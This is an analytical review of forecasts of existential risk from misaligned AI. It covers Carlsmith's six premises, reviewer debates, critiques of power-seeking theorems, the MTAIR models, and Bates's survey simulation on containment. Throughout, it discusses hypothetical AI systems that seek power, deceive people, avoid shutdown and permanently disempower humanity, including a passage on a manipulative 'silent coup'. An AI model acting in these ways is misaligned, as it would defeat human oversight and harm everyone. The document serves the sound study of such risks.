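Aschenbrenner (2021) makes the fullest case for optimism in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. Aschenbrenner thinks other states, competitors and laws already constrain powerful agents with bad aims, such as China and Amazon. A misaligned AI system would likewise emerge among many other capable systems, including narrow ones built for cyber defence, and he doesn't expect it to be hard to set one system against another. He adds that governments could block chip shipments or bomb data centres.

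He concludes that disaster requires either one system improving so fast that nobody can respond, or many systems deceiving people in a correlated way for years.

Carlsmith replies that neither is necessary. He compares people among competing AI systems to chimpanzees, which lost control of their future to humans even though no single human rules the world. Misalignment would be correlated across systems because, if nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. Using one misaligned system to fight another also requires getting it to behave as intended while it fights, which is much the same problem as aligning it.

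Carlsmith points out that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system might pose a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips. It could also buy access to more chips or persuade people to grant it.

The main disagreement is whether humans would have adequate defenses if they couldn't align their own advanced systems. They would still have narrower AI tools, control of hardware and existing military strength. Aschenbrenner thinks these are more than enough, but Carlsmith thinks they are a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep improving.

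Experts also disagree about warning shots. Aschenbrenner can imagine people shutting down a frightening failure, then imposing a moratorium while narrower systems help solve alignment. Carlsmith and Soares both suspect that few systems would be both capable enough to cause such a scare and too weak to defeat humans. Kokotajlo sees many ways that no useful warning would come. Carlsmith's reply is strongest on correlation, where he names a mechanism. Both sides rely mostly on analogy when they discuss the military and political response.

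### Is alignment likely to be much harder than misalignment?

Garfinkel gave this premise 15%, less than half Carlsmith's figure. In his *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he calls the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Garfinkel distrusts talk of an AI system's "objectives" and thinks developers may find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power.

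He also questions what kind of system the premise describes. Thousands of people with different skills developed the International Space Station, using many pieces of software. If AI takes over such work through a similar network of parts, comparisons with human evolution or a single mind may mislead, and keeping people involved at key points becomes a more promising safeguard. Carlsmith agrees that this matters but suspects that much of the hard thinking would still happen inside individual parts, so developers could face the difficulties of both a network and a single mind.

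Thorstad's estimate of 0.1% is far lower, and he too wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence. Several researchers had tried to give a mathematical one, but Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that their theorems do not establish what the risk argument requires.

The claim that power would help with many goals is easy to accept, but it doesn't establish that many kinds of agent will pursue power, or that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

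One theorem he examines comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, the reviewer at the top of the table. Their 2015 model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to get the outcome it values most. Suppose the agent can gain or lose at most *c* in value from the state of one region. If exploiting that region would bring in more than *c* elsewhere, every optimal plan exploits it. Thorstad accepts the mathematics. But the designers choose how much the agent values the region where humans live, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a low value. If the value were high, the agent would move resources towards humans instead.

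Alexander Turner and colleagues published a more sophisticated result in 2021. They define an agent's power in a situation roughly as how well it can expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. They prove that situations with more options give the agent more power under most rearrangements of those rewards. In models like theirs, shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so under most rearrangements the agent does better by avoiding it.

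In reply, Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large closed network of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. A sophisticated agent might see that all the states in Dreamland amount to the same thing, but then counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown. If the agent wouldn't notice, designers could easily keep it harmless by giving it a Dreamland.

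More broadly, he complains that both models barely account for the people who design the system or any moral understanding it might have. There are more ways to harm an old lady than to help her, but that doesn't make a reasonably decent person likely to harm her.

The objection removes one argument for premises 3 and 4, and Thorstad claims little more than that. He allows for less formal arguments, including Carlsmith's. The worries about training on proxies, and about goals that only happened to match good behaviour during training, don't depend on either theorem. A figure as low as 0.1% also requires evidence that alignment will be easy, which the failure of a proof doesn't provide.

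Tests on working AI systems can address part of his complaint, because real developers made the design choices behind those systems. The reviewers and superforecasters gave their estimates between 2021 and 2023, so the table doesn't account for how AI agents behaved in 2025 or 2026. Misaligned behaviour in a controlled test bears mainly on premise 3, especially if it persists after developers have tried to train it away. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires released systems to cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The useful evidence on premise 5 is how quickly people notice and contain an incident outside the laboratory.

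### Does disempowerment count as a catastrophe?

The last premise barely affects the reviewers' totals but accounts for a fifth of the spread among superforecasters. Their median estimate for it fell from 76.5% to 40% between the two rounds. Aschenbrenner gave it 50% because systems that escape correction might be only subtly misaligned and might even have better values than people. Tarsney gave it 80% but thought it plausible that humans should have given such systems power in the first place.

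Carlsmith regards the premise that permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe as largely a question of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Readers who count any such loss as a catastrophe can leave the premise out. That raises the product of the superforecasters' probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%, and Carlsmith's product is then about 10 times theirs instead of about 25 times.

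## What has the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project reported?

In 2023, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) released an interactive model that used the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers as its data. The project began as an attempt to map disagreements about AI risk, and its members hoped to turn the map into numbers that could guide decisions.

MTAIR hasn't published a ranking of the assumptions that drive risk estimates. Its 2021 posts and 2023 article contain none, and the abstract of its 2022 summary report doesn't mention one. The project has published a detailed account of how the inputs depend on one another and a working calculator for Carlsmith's version of the argument. Both are relevant to which assumptions could dominate the estimates.

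### The 2019 map

MTAIR built on a diagram from Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which sets out fifteen disputed questions and draws arrows between the answers. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Someone who answers yes has more reason to expect that a catastrophic failure would be hard to spot in advance, and therefore to want something close to a proof that a system is aligned. Someone who answers no can rely more on noticing and correcting mistakes.

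In Carlsmith's terms, that chain links the kind of system people build (premise 2) to their chances of correcting it (premise 5). But the arrows have no probabilities. Cottier and Shah describe them as flows of evidence or soft relations, so the diagram can show that two questions are connected but not how much the answer to one should change the answer to the other.

The map also covers mostly technical questions. One reader commented that it left out the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default, which matters a great deal for deployment incentives.

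### How the modules feed one another

David Manheim, Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander led the effort to extend the map. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded it for one year, and team members from outside the laboratory continued it afterwards. The team presented a preliminary version in eight posts, collected in Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), and then in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

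The team's central term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that people do. Carlsmith's APS systems need to outperform the best humans at only one kind of task that brings power, so forecasts for the two aren't interchangeable.

The report goes through the modules in roughly this order:

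| Module | What it asks | What it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies and priors | What evolution and the brain suggest about how hard intelligence is to build | Paths to HLMI and takeoff |
| Paths to HLMI | When HLMI arrives, and by which method | Time left for safety research, and which kinds of research are needed |
| Takeoff | How fast and how abruptly capabilities grow afterwards | Chances of correcting mistakes, and of one project pulling far ahead |
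| Learned optimisation | Whether training produces systems with goals of their own | Whether HLMI resists correction |
| Safety research | Whether particular research programmes succeed | Alignment before HLMI, or correction after it |
| Failure modes | Which catastrophic outcomes follow | Final output |

The paths module models a single premise in detail. It divides a project's likely budget by the price of computation to get the computing power available each year, then compares that with several estimates of what HLMI would require. One estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and another extrapolates from how current systems improve with more computing power.

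The module makes this comparison separately for different methods, including today's deep learning, simulated evolution and emulation of a human brain. The earliest date on which any method succeeds becomes the arrival date. The team saw two opposing biases in this approach. The earliest of several uncertain dates is likely to be too early. But each method needs both hardware and software, so its own date is the later of two uncertain dates, which is likely to be too late. The team didn't know which bias was larger. Carlsmith's timelines premise covers all of this with a single estimate, 65%.

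*Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Sammy Martin, 2021) describes the final module's two main outputs. In the first, a project or coalition gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition, and its aims lead it to cause an existential catastrophe. In the second, nobody gains such an advantage, but people lose control, either gradually as many HLMI systems gain influence or suddenly when systems that society depends on fail together.

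These outputs cover more than misaligned-AI catastrophe. They include cases where an AI gains a decisive advantage while doing exactly what its operators want, if the operators have terrible aims. One version of the second output involves no technical misalignment: people use obedient AI to compete until they have destroyed most of what they value. The full model would therefore give a higher total than Carlsmith's premises, even with the same assumptions about alignment.

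In MTAIR's model, misaligned HLMI requires that HLMI arises, that nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and that nobody can correct it as they go. Correction therefore comes earlier than in Carlsmith's argument, where premise 5 concerns recovery after misaligned systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. MTAIR's model ignores recovery from a temporary loss of control, which Cottier, Eth and Martin list among its limits. A forecaster who expects people to fix problems early would lower the probability of misaligned HLMI in that model, but might lower the probability of premise 4 in Carlsmith's argument.

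### Candidate drivers without a ranking

Cottier, Eth and Martin name "three major drivers" of the outcomes: misaligned HLMI, decisive strategic advantage, and influence-seeking behaviour (a tendency to gain resources or manipulate people as a means to other goals). They use the phrase for the inputs immediately before the outcomes in the diagram. They give no probabilities for the three and didn't vary them to see which changes the risk most.

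The model's structure does suggest another candidate, the speed of progress after HLMI, which enters the model in at least three places. Faster progress leaves less time to catch and correct misbehaviour, widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals, and makes society more likely to become dependent on AI before anyone can pull back. Carlsmith has no premise for takeoff speed, so a forecaster using his six steps has to account for it in several of them. Because the speed of progress affects the outcome by several routes, it may matter more than any one route suggests, but that depends on the strength of each connection, which MTAIR did not quantify.

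In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (2021), Manheim argued that experts need to agree on what a question means before giving a probability. If two experts define high-level machine intelligence differently, the average of their predicted arrival dates means little. His group therefore planned to begin with pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which participants group cards bearing AI safety terms however they find useful and explain their choices. The researchers had tried this among themselves but not yet with outside experts, and they hadn't worked out how to summarise the results. Manheim accepted that the conceptual model might be more valuable than any numbers.

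The same post introduced "meta-uncertainties", which should affect a decision-maker's confidence in the model but don't correspond to any question in it. Examples include the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the team had drawn the diagram wrongly. In 2023 the project used the term more narrowly, mainly for a probability distribution over a subjective probability.

### The 2023 model

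*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* describes a much simpler structure than the 2021 diagrams. The modellers built a single argument, Carlsmith's, in Analytica, a visual modelling program. The model has about 150 objects, including variables, inputs and controls. Users set a slider for each of the six premises, and the model multiplies the values and shows the running product after each step. Users can also load the answers of any of Carlsmith's reviewers.

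To represent disagreement, the model replaces each single probability with a logit-normal distribution, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the odds (the logit). Converted back into probabilities, its values always stay between 0% and 100%. The modellers centred each curve on the reviewers' median answer to the corresponding question and matched its spread to the spread of their answers on the logit scale.

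For example, if the median answer is 65% and the standard deviation of the logits is 1.5, one standard deviation either way covers probabilities from about 29% to 89%. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the six curves.

The article gives several results that look inconsistent until they are matched with their settings.

| Result | Settings | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37% | One set of slider values in a screenshot | The product of those six values |
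| 9.15% | Reviewers' median, no added spread | A single point estimate |
| 10% above 17%, 5% above 27% | "Median of all reviewers" with "Reviewer's spread" | The upper end of the fitted distribution |
| 50% below 1%, 10% above 15% | Spread added; choice of reviewers not stated | The middle and upper end of a fitted distribution |

The gap between 9.15% and 1% comes mainly from adding the spread. For example, if two conditions each have an equal chance of being 10% or 90% likely, multiplying their central values of 50% gives 25%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the average is also 25%, but the median is 9%. With six uncertain premises, the median can fall much further. The smaller gap at the upper end, between 15% and 17%, may come from a different choice of reviewers or from random variation between simulations, but the article doesn't give enough detail to tell.

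The 9.15% figure is also higher than a typical reviewer's estimate. Nine reviewers answered all six questions, and multiplying each reviewer's answers together gives a median of 3.5%. Multiplying the median answers to each question across all the published reviews gives about 10%. The model's figure is much closer to this second result, which combines typical answers from different people.

Using these medians also changes Carlsmith's ranking by maximum multiplier:

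| Premise | Reviewers' median | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 1.43 |
| Deployment incentives | 80% | 1.25 |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 1.54 |
| High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 1.54 |
| Permanent disempowerment | 50% | 2.00 |
| Existential catastrophe | 85% | 1.18 |

Disempowerment now ranks first on its own, and alignment difficulty drops to a tie with high-impact power-seeking. The reviewers assigned a higher probability to alignment being hard than Carlsmith did, so that premise has less room to raise the total.

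The modellers read the fitted curve as a description of expert opinion, with about 5% of experts putting the risk above 27%. But three of the twelve actual reviewers gave overall estimates of 30% or more, though one of them, Soares, has no six-step total to compare. The model draws the answers to the six questions independently, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high answers to nearly all of them. Independent draws seldom produce that combination, so the curve probably understates how many experts hold very high estimates.

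### How much weight should the outside view get?

Carlsmith's six-premise argument is an inside view, which estimates a risk from the steps that would produce it. An outside view estimates the risk from similar cases or the record of similar predictions. The 2023 model lets users combine the two, partly to allow for unnoticed mistakes in Carlsmith's argument.

The modellers discuss five reference classes, which don't all support the same conclusion. The "second species" argument, which supports a high estimate, is that advanced AI would be like a new species and could displace humans, as humans displaced other animals. The poor record of past predictions of extinction supports a low estimate. One reason for that record may be "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to forget that people respond to warnings. The third class is claims that the present century is unusually important. These look improbable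 if every century is equally likely to be the important one, but today's economic growth can't continue for more than a few thousand years, so some dramatic change may be near. The last two classes are the records of long-range futurism and of predictions about transformative technology, and both give reasons to distrust confident forecasts.

Users turn these considerations into credences between 0 (no risk) and 1 (certain catastrophe). They also choose how much each view counts relative to the outside view, whose weight is fixed at 1. A weight of 3 on the world model, the project's name for Carlsmith's argument, makes that argument count three times as much as the outside view.

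The article doesn't state the formula that combines the two or give a worked result. If the model takes a simple weighted average, the final figure is:

final estimate = (w × world model + outside view) ÷ (w + 1)

Here *w* is the weight on the world model. The next table applies this to the reviewers' 9.15%, with two invented outside-view credences.

| Weight on world model : outside view | Outside view at 1% | Outside view at 30% |
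|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| 1 : 3 | 3.0% | 24.8% |

Giving the outside view more weight lowers the estimate for someone persuaded by the record of failed predictions and raises it for someone persuaded by the second-species argument. The weight therefore can't be ranked as a driver without knowing what probability the outside view gives. At equal weights, moving that probability from 1% to 30% nearly quadruples the final estimate. Certainty about disempowerment, the premise with the largest multiplier, would raise the estimate only from 5.1% to just under 10%. For someone unsure where in the 1% to 30% range the outside view falls, the choice of reference class matters more than any of Carlsmith's premises.

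The formula for combining the two views also matters. With the outside view at 1% and equal weights, the simple average is 5.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.1%. Changing the weights from 3:1 to 1:1 lowers the estimate by about as much.

Blending the premise-based estimate with an outside view also reduces every premise's influence on the total. For example, averaging Carlsmith's 5.1% with an outside view of 10% gives 7.6%. If alignment difficulty became certain, the product of the six premises would rise to 12.8%, a factor of 2.5, but the blended estimate would rise only to 11.4%, a factor of about 1.5. The premises keep the same order of influence, but setting any one of them to zero would no longer make the total zero, because the outside view alone contributes five percentage points.

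### What the workshop participants would change

In a comment under the article, an MTAIR researcher reported on a workshop about the model with fellows of PIBBSS, a research fellowship. The participants thought the default settings gave the outside view too little weight and suggested equal weights. They noted that financial markets didn't seem to expect transformative AI soon, and that few people outside the field had closely scrutinised the arguments about alignment difficulty. The market argument dates from 2023 and would need checking against current prices and investment. It is also mostly about timelines, so it gives only an indirect reason to discount the later premises.

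Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into the likelihood that people will build misaligned APS systems (3a) and the difficulty of creating aligned ones (3b). Carlsmith's wording covers only the difficulty, but careless developers could build a misaligned system even if alignment were fairly easy.

To illustrate the split's possible effect with invented numbers, suppose there is a 40% chance that alignment is much harder than misalignment. Suppose also that the chance of someone building a misaligned system is 90% if it is much harder and 20% if it isn't. The overall probability that someone builds one is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. Certainty that alignment is much harder would raise this to 90%, about 1.9 times as high, and certainty that it isn't would still leave 20%. Difficulty therefore affects the estimate less than in Carlsmith's version, and how carefully developers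 behave affects it more.

The participants also pointed out that even if alignment is hard, a careful project might have aligned APS systems while a reckless competitor doesn't. Anyone estimating premise 4 has to average over very different worlds, including some in which aligned systems help with defence and some in which a misaligned system appears too suddenly for anyone to react. The trillion-dollar threshold fits some of these worlds badly, such as one with a silent coup that relies on manipulation and economic pressure. This makes the later answers hard to interpret, and it may be one reason the reviewers placed the same expectation under different premises.

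The timelines premise is also hard to quantify, because most available forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, which usually means human-level performance across many tasks. A system could match people on every task that takes them less than a minute of thought and still lack the long-term planning that makes APS systems dangerous. Participants doubted that anyone could easily convert these forecasts into estimates for APS systems.

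The project's researchers thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with one that leaned equally far towards pessimism. They also noted that Carlsmith's structure leaves out disasters that rapid technological and social change could cause without any AI system seeking power.

### AMTAIR and automatic extraction

Meyer (2025) estimates that building a model by hand with MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 expert-hours (*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, master's thesis, University of Bayreuth, chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). Changes in the evidence meant rebuilding much of the model, and users needed to know how to use Analytica. The thesis proposes using language models to do much of the model-building.

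Meyer's system, AMTAIR, turns a written argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. The system first records the claims and which ones influence which, in a text format called ArgDown. It then adds probabilities in BayesDown, an extension of ArgDown that Meyer developed for the thesis. Separating these stages lets a reader check the structure before arguing about the numbers. For correlated inputs, Meyer suggests assuming independence first, using sensitivity analysis to find where that assumption matters, and adding correlations there.

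The chapter credits MTAIR with sensitivity analysis that revealed which questions mattered, but doesn't rank them. In 2021, the project said that a finished model would make such analysis possible.

Extracted numbers need checking, as two of the chapter's own examples show. One is a sample BayesDown entry in which the probability of disempowerment is 20%, and the probability of catastrophe is 95% if disempowerment happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Those figures imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, but the entry lists 5%. A program could catch this kind of inconsistency.

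In the other example, the chapter attributes to Carlsmith the probabilities 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%. Only the third and fourth match his own figures. The product is 6.4%, close enough to the 5% the chapter gives as the total that a reader might not notice the mismatched figures. But the maximum multipliers change a good deal. The multiplier for timelines falls from 1.54 to 1.25, while the one for the last premise rises from 1.05 to 1.54.

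## Which premise best separates low-risk from high-risk worlds in simulation?

Unlike MTAIR, Bates has published a ranking of the premises, based on a survey and a simulation. It appeared in an October 2022 essay he wrote for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropy that was offering money to anyone who could change its views on AI risk. He expected MTAIR to produce better numbers soon and offered his own as a stopgap.

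The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest with 135 entries. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries, so the prize doesn't mean they agreed with the essay's ranking.

### The survey and its six questions

On 9 October 2022, Bates, who writes on the forums as Froolow, posted *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, which asked people interested in AI risk to fill in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. Forty-two readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten replied, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts.

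A new survey was needed because the Future Fund's question differed from Carlsmith's. The Future Fund asked how likely a catastrophe from loss of control would be if people developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the survey has no timelines premise and no 2070 deadline for the catastrophe. It adds a premise that nobody deliberately gives the AI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity, which keeps deliberate misuse out of the total.

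The survey also uses a weaker version of Carlsmith's fourth premise. Carlsmith asks whether released systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, while the survey asks only whether the AGI will receive "high-impact" inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage. A forecaster who expects people to shut down a misbehaving system after a few small incidents would give Carlsmith's fourth premise a low probability. In the survey, that forecaster would have to lower the next answer instead, on whether the AGI goes on to disempower humanity. Bates calls preventing this "containment", and as he words it, containment includes more ways of avoiding disempowerment than Carlsmith's fifth premise does.

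The table shows the average answers, each a geometric mean of odds converted back into a probability. Bates published the first two columns of figures, and the third follows from them if everyone answered every question.

| Question, assuming the earlier answers hold | All 42 | 14 experts | Other 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% | 71% |
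| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 59% |
| It receives high-impact inputs | 85.1% | 85.9% | 85% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity (containment fails) | 57.0% | 75.9% | 46% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 85% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% | 14% |
| Total when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% | 17% |

### How the simulation ranks the premises

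The simulation borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used in 2018 to study why humans have found no signs of alien civilisations. For each of six questions, the program picks a respondent at random and takes that person's answer, so the answers usually come from different people. Multiplying the six answers gives a synthetic estimate of the risk, which probably matches no single respondent's view. The program does this 5,000 times, and Bates treats each result as a possible world with its own level of risk.

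About 51% of the runs had a risk below 3%, even though multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Because the model multiplies the answers, one low answer keeps the total low even when the others are high. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would not raise it. About 5% of runs had a risk of 50% or more. Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is an average of all the runs. Critics dispute his choice of average and his assumption that answers to different questions are independent.

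To rank the premises, he labeled runs below 3% "safe" worlds and those above 35% "dangerous" ones, and set aside everything in between. For each premise he then drew two curves, one of the values sampled in the safe runs and one of those sampled in the dangerous runs. The more the two curves differ, the more learning the value of that premise helps us tell which kind of world this is.

An invented example with three questions and two respondents shows how this works. The first respondent gives 95% for incentives, 50% for alignment being hard and 5% for containment failing. The second gives 90%, 80% and 90%. Combining their answers in every possible way produces eight equally likely runs. Two have a risk below 3%, two have risks of 3.6% and 3.8%, and four are above 35%.

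| Premise | Answers in the two low-risk runs | Answers in the four high-risk runs |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | One 95%, one 90% | Two 95%, two 90% |
| Alignment is hard | Both 50% | Two 50%, two 80% |
| Containment fails | Both 5% | All 90% |

Containment separates the low-risk and high-risk groups perfectly. Incentives don't separate them at all, because both respondents gave almost the same answer. Alignment difficulty separates them partly, because an answer of 80% rules out the low-risk group but an answer of 50% is compatible with either.

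### Two premises stood out

In the real simulation, the two curves for incentives almost overlapped. The average answer was 97%, so few respondents can have doubted that people would have strong reasons to build AGI, and the program seldom drew a value low enough to reduce the estimated risk much.

Alignment difficulty separated the two groups better. Many of the low-risk runs had drawn a value of 20% or less, and Bates reports that almost none of the high-risk runs had. This is partly inevitable, because one answer of 20% caps the total at 20% and keeps the run out of the high-risk group. The method therefore favours any premise that a fair number of people gave a low answer to.

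The two most informative premises were deliberate misuse and containment. For containment, the useful threshold is a probability of permanent disempowerment of about 50%. For misuse, Bates puts the threshold at about 60%, but it isn't clear which probability he means. His sentence refers to the probability that somebody gives an AI the task of ending humanity, whereas the model's premise is that nobody does.

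Bates then set misuse aside for a reason unrelated to the curves. A run can count as low-risk on that premise because somebody is likely to use AI to kill most of humanity on purpose. The risk of losing control is low in such a world, but the world is not safe. He recommended that funders study containment, the remaining premise, partly because few people had tried to quantify it.

He adds that if people could contain a hostile AI with a probability of about 60% or better, the world would very likely be a safe one. The survey averages don't support this at 60% itself. If containment fails 40% of the time and the other five answers stay at their averages, the estimated risk is 13%, more than four times his 3% limit for a safe world. Getting under that limit would require a failure rate below about 9%. A 40% failure rate does almost rule out the high-risk group, because the other five answers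 would have to multiply to more than 87.5% for the risk to pass 35%.

Bates warns that the curves are very easy to misread. Each curve shows the distribution within its own group but not the group's size, and low-risk runs outnumber high-risk ones by more than six to one (about 51% of all runs versus about 8%). If an answer on containment were six times as common in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group, a reader of the curves would take it as a sign of danger, but a run with that answer would be about equally likely to belong to either group.

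### Experts and everyone else

The self-described experts put the chance that containment fails at about 3 in 4, and the other respondents put it at about 1 in 2. Bates calls this the only major difference between the groups and says it appears to account for almost all of the gap between their totals.

Containment accounts for most of the gap between the experts' 30% and the non-experts' 14%, though "almost all" overstates it. Measured on a log scale, as with Carlsmith's reviewers, its share is 64%. Another 21% comes from deliberate misuse, which the experts thought less likely, leaving more probability for a loss of control. The remaining four questions account for about 15%. If the non-experts adopted only the experts' figure for containment, their total would rise from 14% to 22%, about halfway to the experts' total.

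Bates concludes from this that people trying to persuade others that AI is dangerous achieve little by arguing that alignment will be hard, because non-experts already agree. He suggests that non-experts think of AI a bit like virus research, where somebody will do something stupid and start a pandemic, but somebody else will probably come up with a vaccine.

Bates suspects that the gap exists because people who already found AI very worrying were the ones who put in the time to become experts. The gap doesn't show that people come to doubt containment as they learn more about AI. His 14 experts' direct estimate of the risk, 39%, is similar to estimates from people who work in the field. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the answers of 44 people working on long-term AI risk at organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.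 Their mean answers to two questions about existential risk were roughly 30% and 40%. But both groups could be made up disproportionately of people who were already worried about AI.

The superforecasters' final median for permanent disempowerment was only 5%, even though their question assumed that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Replacing the survey's 57% with 5%, and changing nothing else, cuts the total from 18.7% to under 2%. This is also the question that divides Bates's experts from his other respondents, but both groups are much further from the superforecasters than from each other.

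### Containment or alignment difficulty?

Bates's essay is inconsistent about which premise best separates low-risk from high-risk worlds. In the results section and the advice to funders, Bates picks containment. In the conclusion, he writes that the best early sign of which kind of world we are in would be how likely alignment is to be easy. He repeats this claim in the summary of the contest version. In the summary of the Effective Altruism Forum version, he picks containment instead, though he still picks alignment in the conclusion.

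Bates most likely corrected the summary but missed the conclusion. Containment also has the better support, since the detailed discussion of the curves favours it. But Bates compared the curves by eye and gave no measure of the distance between them, such as the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative curves, so readers can't tell whether containment separates low-risk from high-risk worlds much better than alignment difficulty does or only slightly better.

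Maximum multipliers are a rough check on the ranking from the curves, and across all 42 respondents they agree with it. Certainty that containment would fail would multiply the total by 1.75, compared with 1.60 for nobody misusing the AI and 1.37 for alignment being hard. Among the 14 experts, the no-misuse premise comes first at 1.44, and containment and alignment difficulty tie at 1.32. Containment's lead on this measure therefore comes from the non-experts, who were less sure that it would fail. Bates also ran the simulation on the experts alone, and between 35% and 40% of those runs fell below 3%. But he compared the premises only for the full survey, so his results don't show whether containment would still lead among the experts.

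### A few low answers, and some unclear questions

Most of the low-risk runs result from a few very low answers. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any answers below 10%, and five of them gave 14 of the 19 such answers. Because the simulation shuffles the answers, at least 37% of runs include one or more of those 19. Replacing a handful of the volunteers could have changed the curves noticeably.

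Containment seems to separate low-risk from high-risk worlds more reliably than the other premises. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to every question raised the headline estimate from 1.6% to about 7%, and containment was the only question whose answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. The low answers on alignment difficulty came mostly from outliers, whereas doubts about whether an AI could defeat humanity were more widespread.

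Some of the spread may come from respondents interpreting the questions differently. Bates found that they had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. Thomas Kwa, a respondent, answered 70% to the containment question but objected to its wording in a comment on the *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*. He put the chance that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI would disempower humanity at more than 80%. But he expected the first AGI to be too weak to do this unless capabilities grew very fast, and thought other systems might become powerful over the following days or years. His answer therefore depended on whether the question meant the first AGI or any later one.

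The ranking method can't distinguish this confusion from real uncertainty. If half the respondents have the first system in mind and half have its successors, their answers will spread out even if they agree about everything, and the premise will look more informative than it is. The survey could also hide uncertainty because it asked for single numbers, and some respondents complained that their real view had two peaks. Someone who thought the chance of containment failing was either 5% or 95%, but didn't know which, could only write something like 50%. The simulation would then treat that as a middling answer, even though this is the sort of premise that separates low-risk from high-risk worlds.

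The survey also didn't specify whether respondents should assume that no other disaster had happened first. Bates expected this to make the answers slightly too high on average. He changed every 0% answer to 1% and every 100% answer to 99%, because neither extreme has usable odds. This also keeps a single 0% answer from setting a run's risk to zero.

### Where the 3% and 35% limits come from

Bates's limits of 3% for low-risk worlds and 35% for high-risk worlds match the thresholds for two different Future Fund prizes. The Future Fund put the probability of catastrophe from loss of control at 15%, assuming that people develop AGI by 2070. It offered $500,000 for analysis that moved its estimate to 7% or 35%, and $1.5 million for analysis that moved it below 3% or above 75%. The limits are sensible for persuading that funder, but nothing in the simulation makes 3% or 35% a natural dividing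 line.

Moving a limit can change how important a premise appears. In the three-question example, raising the low-risk limit from 3% to 4% adds the two middle runs to the low-risk group. Alignment difficulty is then evenly split between 50% and 80% in both groups, so it no longer separates them, but containment still separates them perfectly. The real simulation has far more runs near its limits, and about two-fifths of all runs fall between the two limits. Repeating the comparison with several pairs of limits would show whether containment still separates the groups best, but Bates reports only one pair.

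### Learning about a premise and changing it

Bates values telling high-risk worlds from low-risk ones because it would affect what people should do. In a high-risk world, he argues, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they could treat AGI as they treat natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust and spending heavily only after an outbreak. If so, finding out which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary precautions.

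That is a reason to learn more about containment, but it doesn't show that containment is the best place to reduce the risk. Incentives ranked last because almost everyone agrees that they will be strong. A treaty or tax that halved the probability of strong incentives would still lower the total risk exactly as much as halving the probability that containment fails. The better target is whichever probability is easier to halve, and the simulation contains no information about that.

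How much people can do about containment also depends on why the answers differ. Respondents might disagree about a fact that is already settled, such as whether a system much more capable than people could get around any defence people might build. Research could then reveal the answer but not improve it. Or they might disagree about choices not yet made, such as whether governments will pay for monitoring and keep a reliable way to shut down data centres. A low answer is then partly a forecast that people will do this work, and funding it makes the forecast more likely to come true. Respondents gave one number covering both, so two people who answered 50% could disagree entirely about whether spending on containment would achieve anything.

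## Do the results survive correlated inputs and a different model structure?

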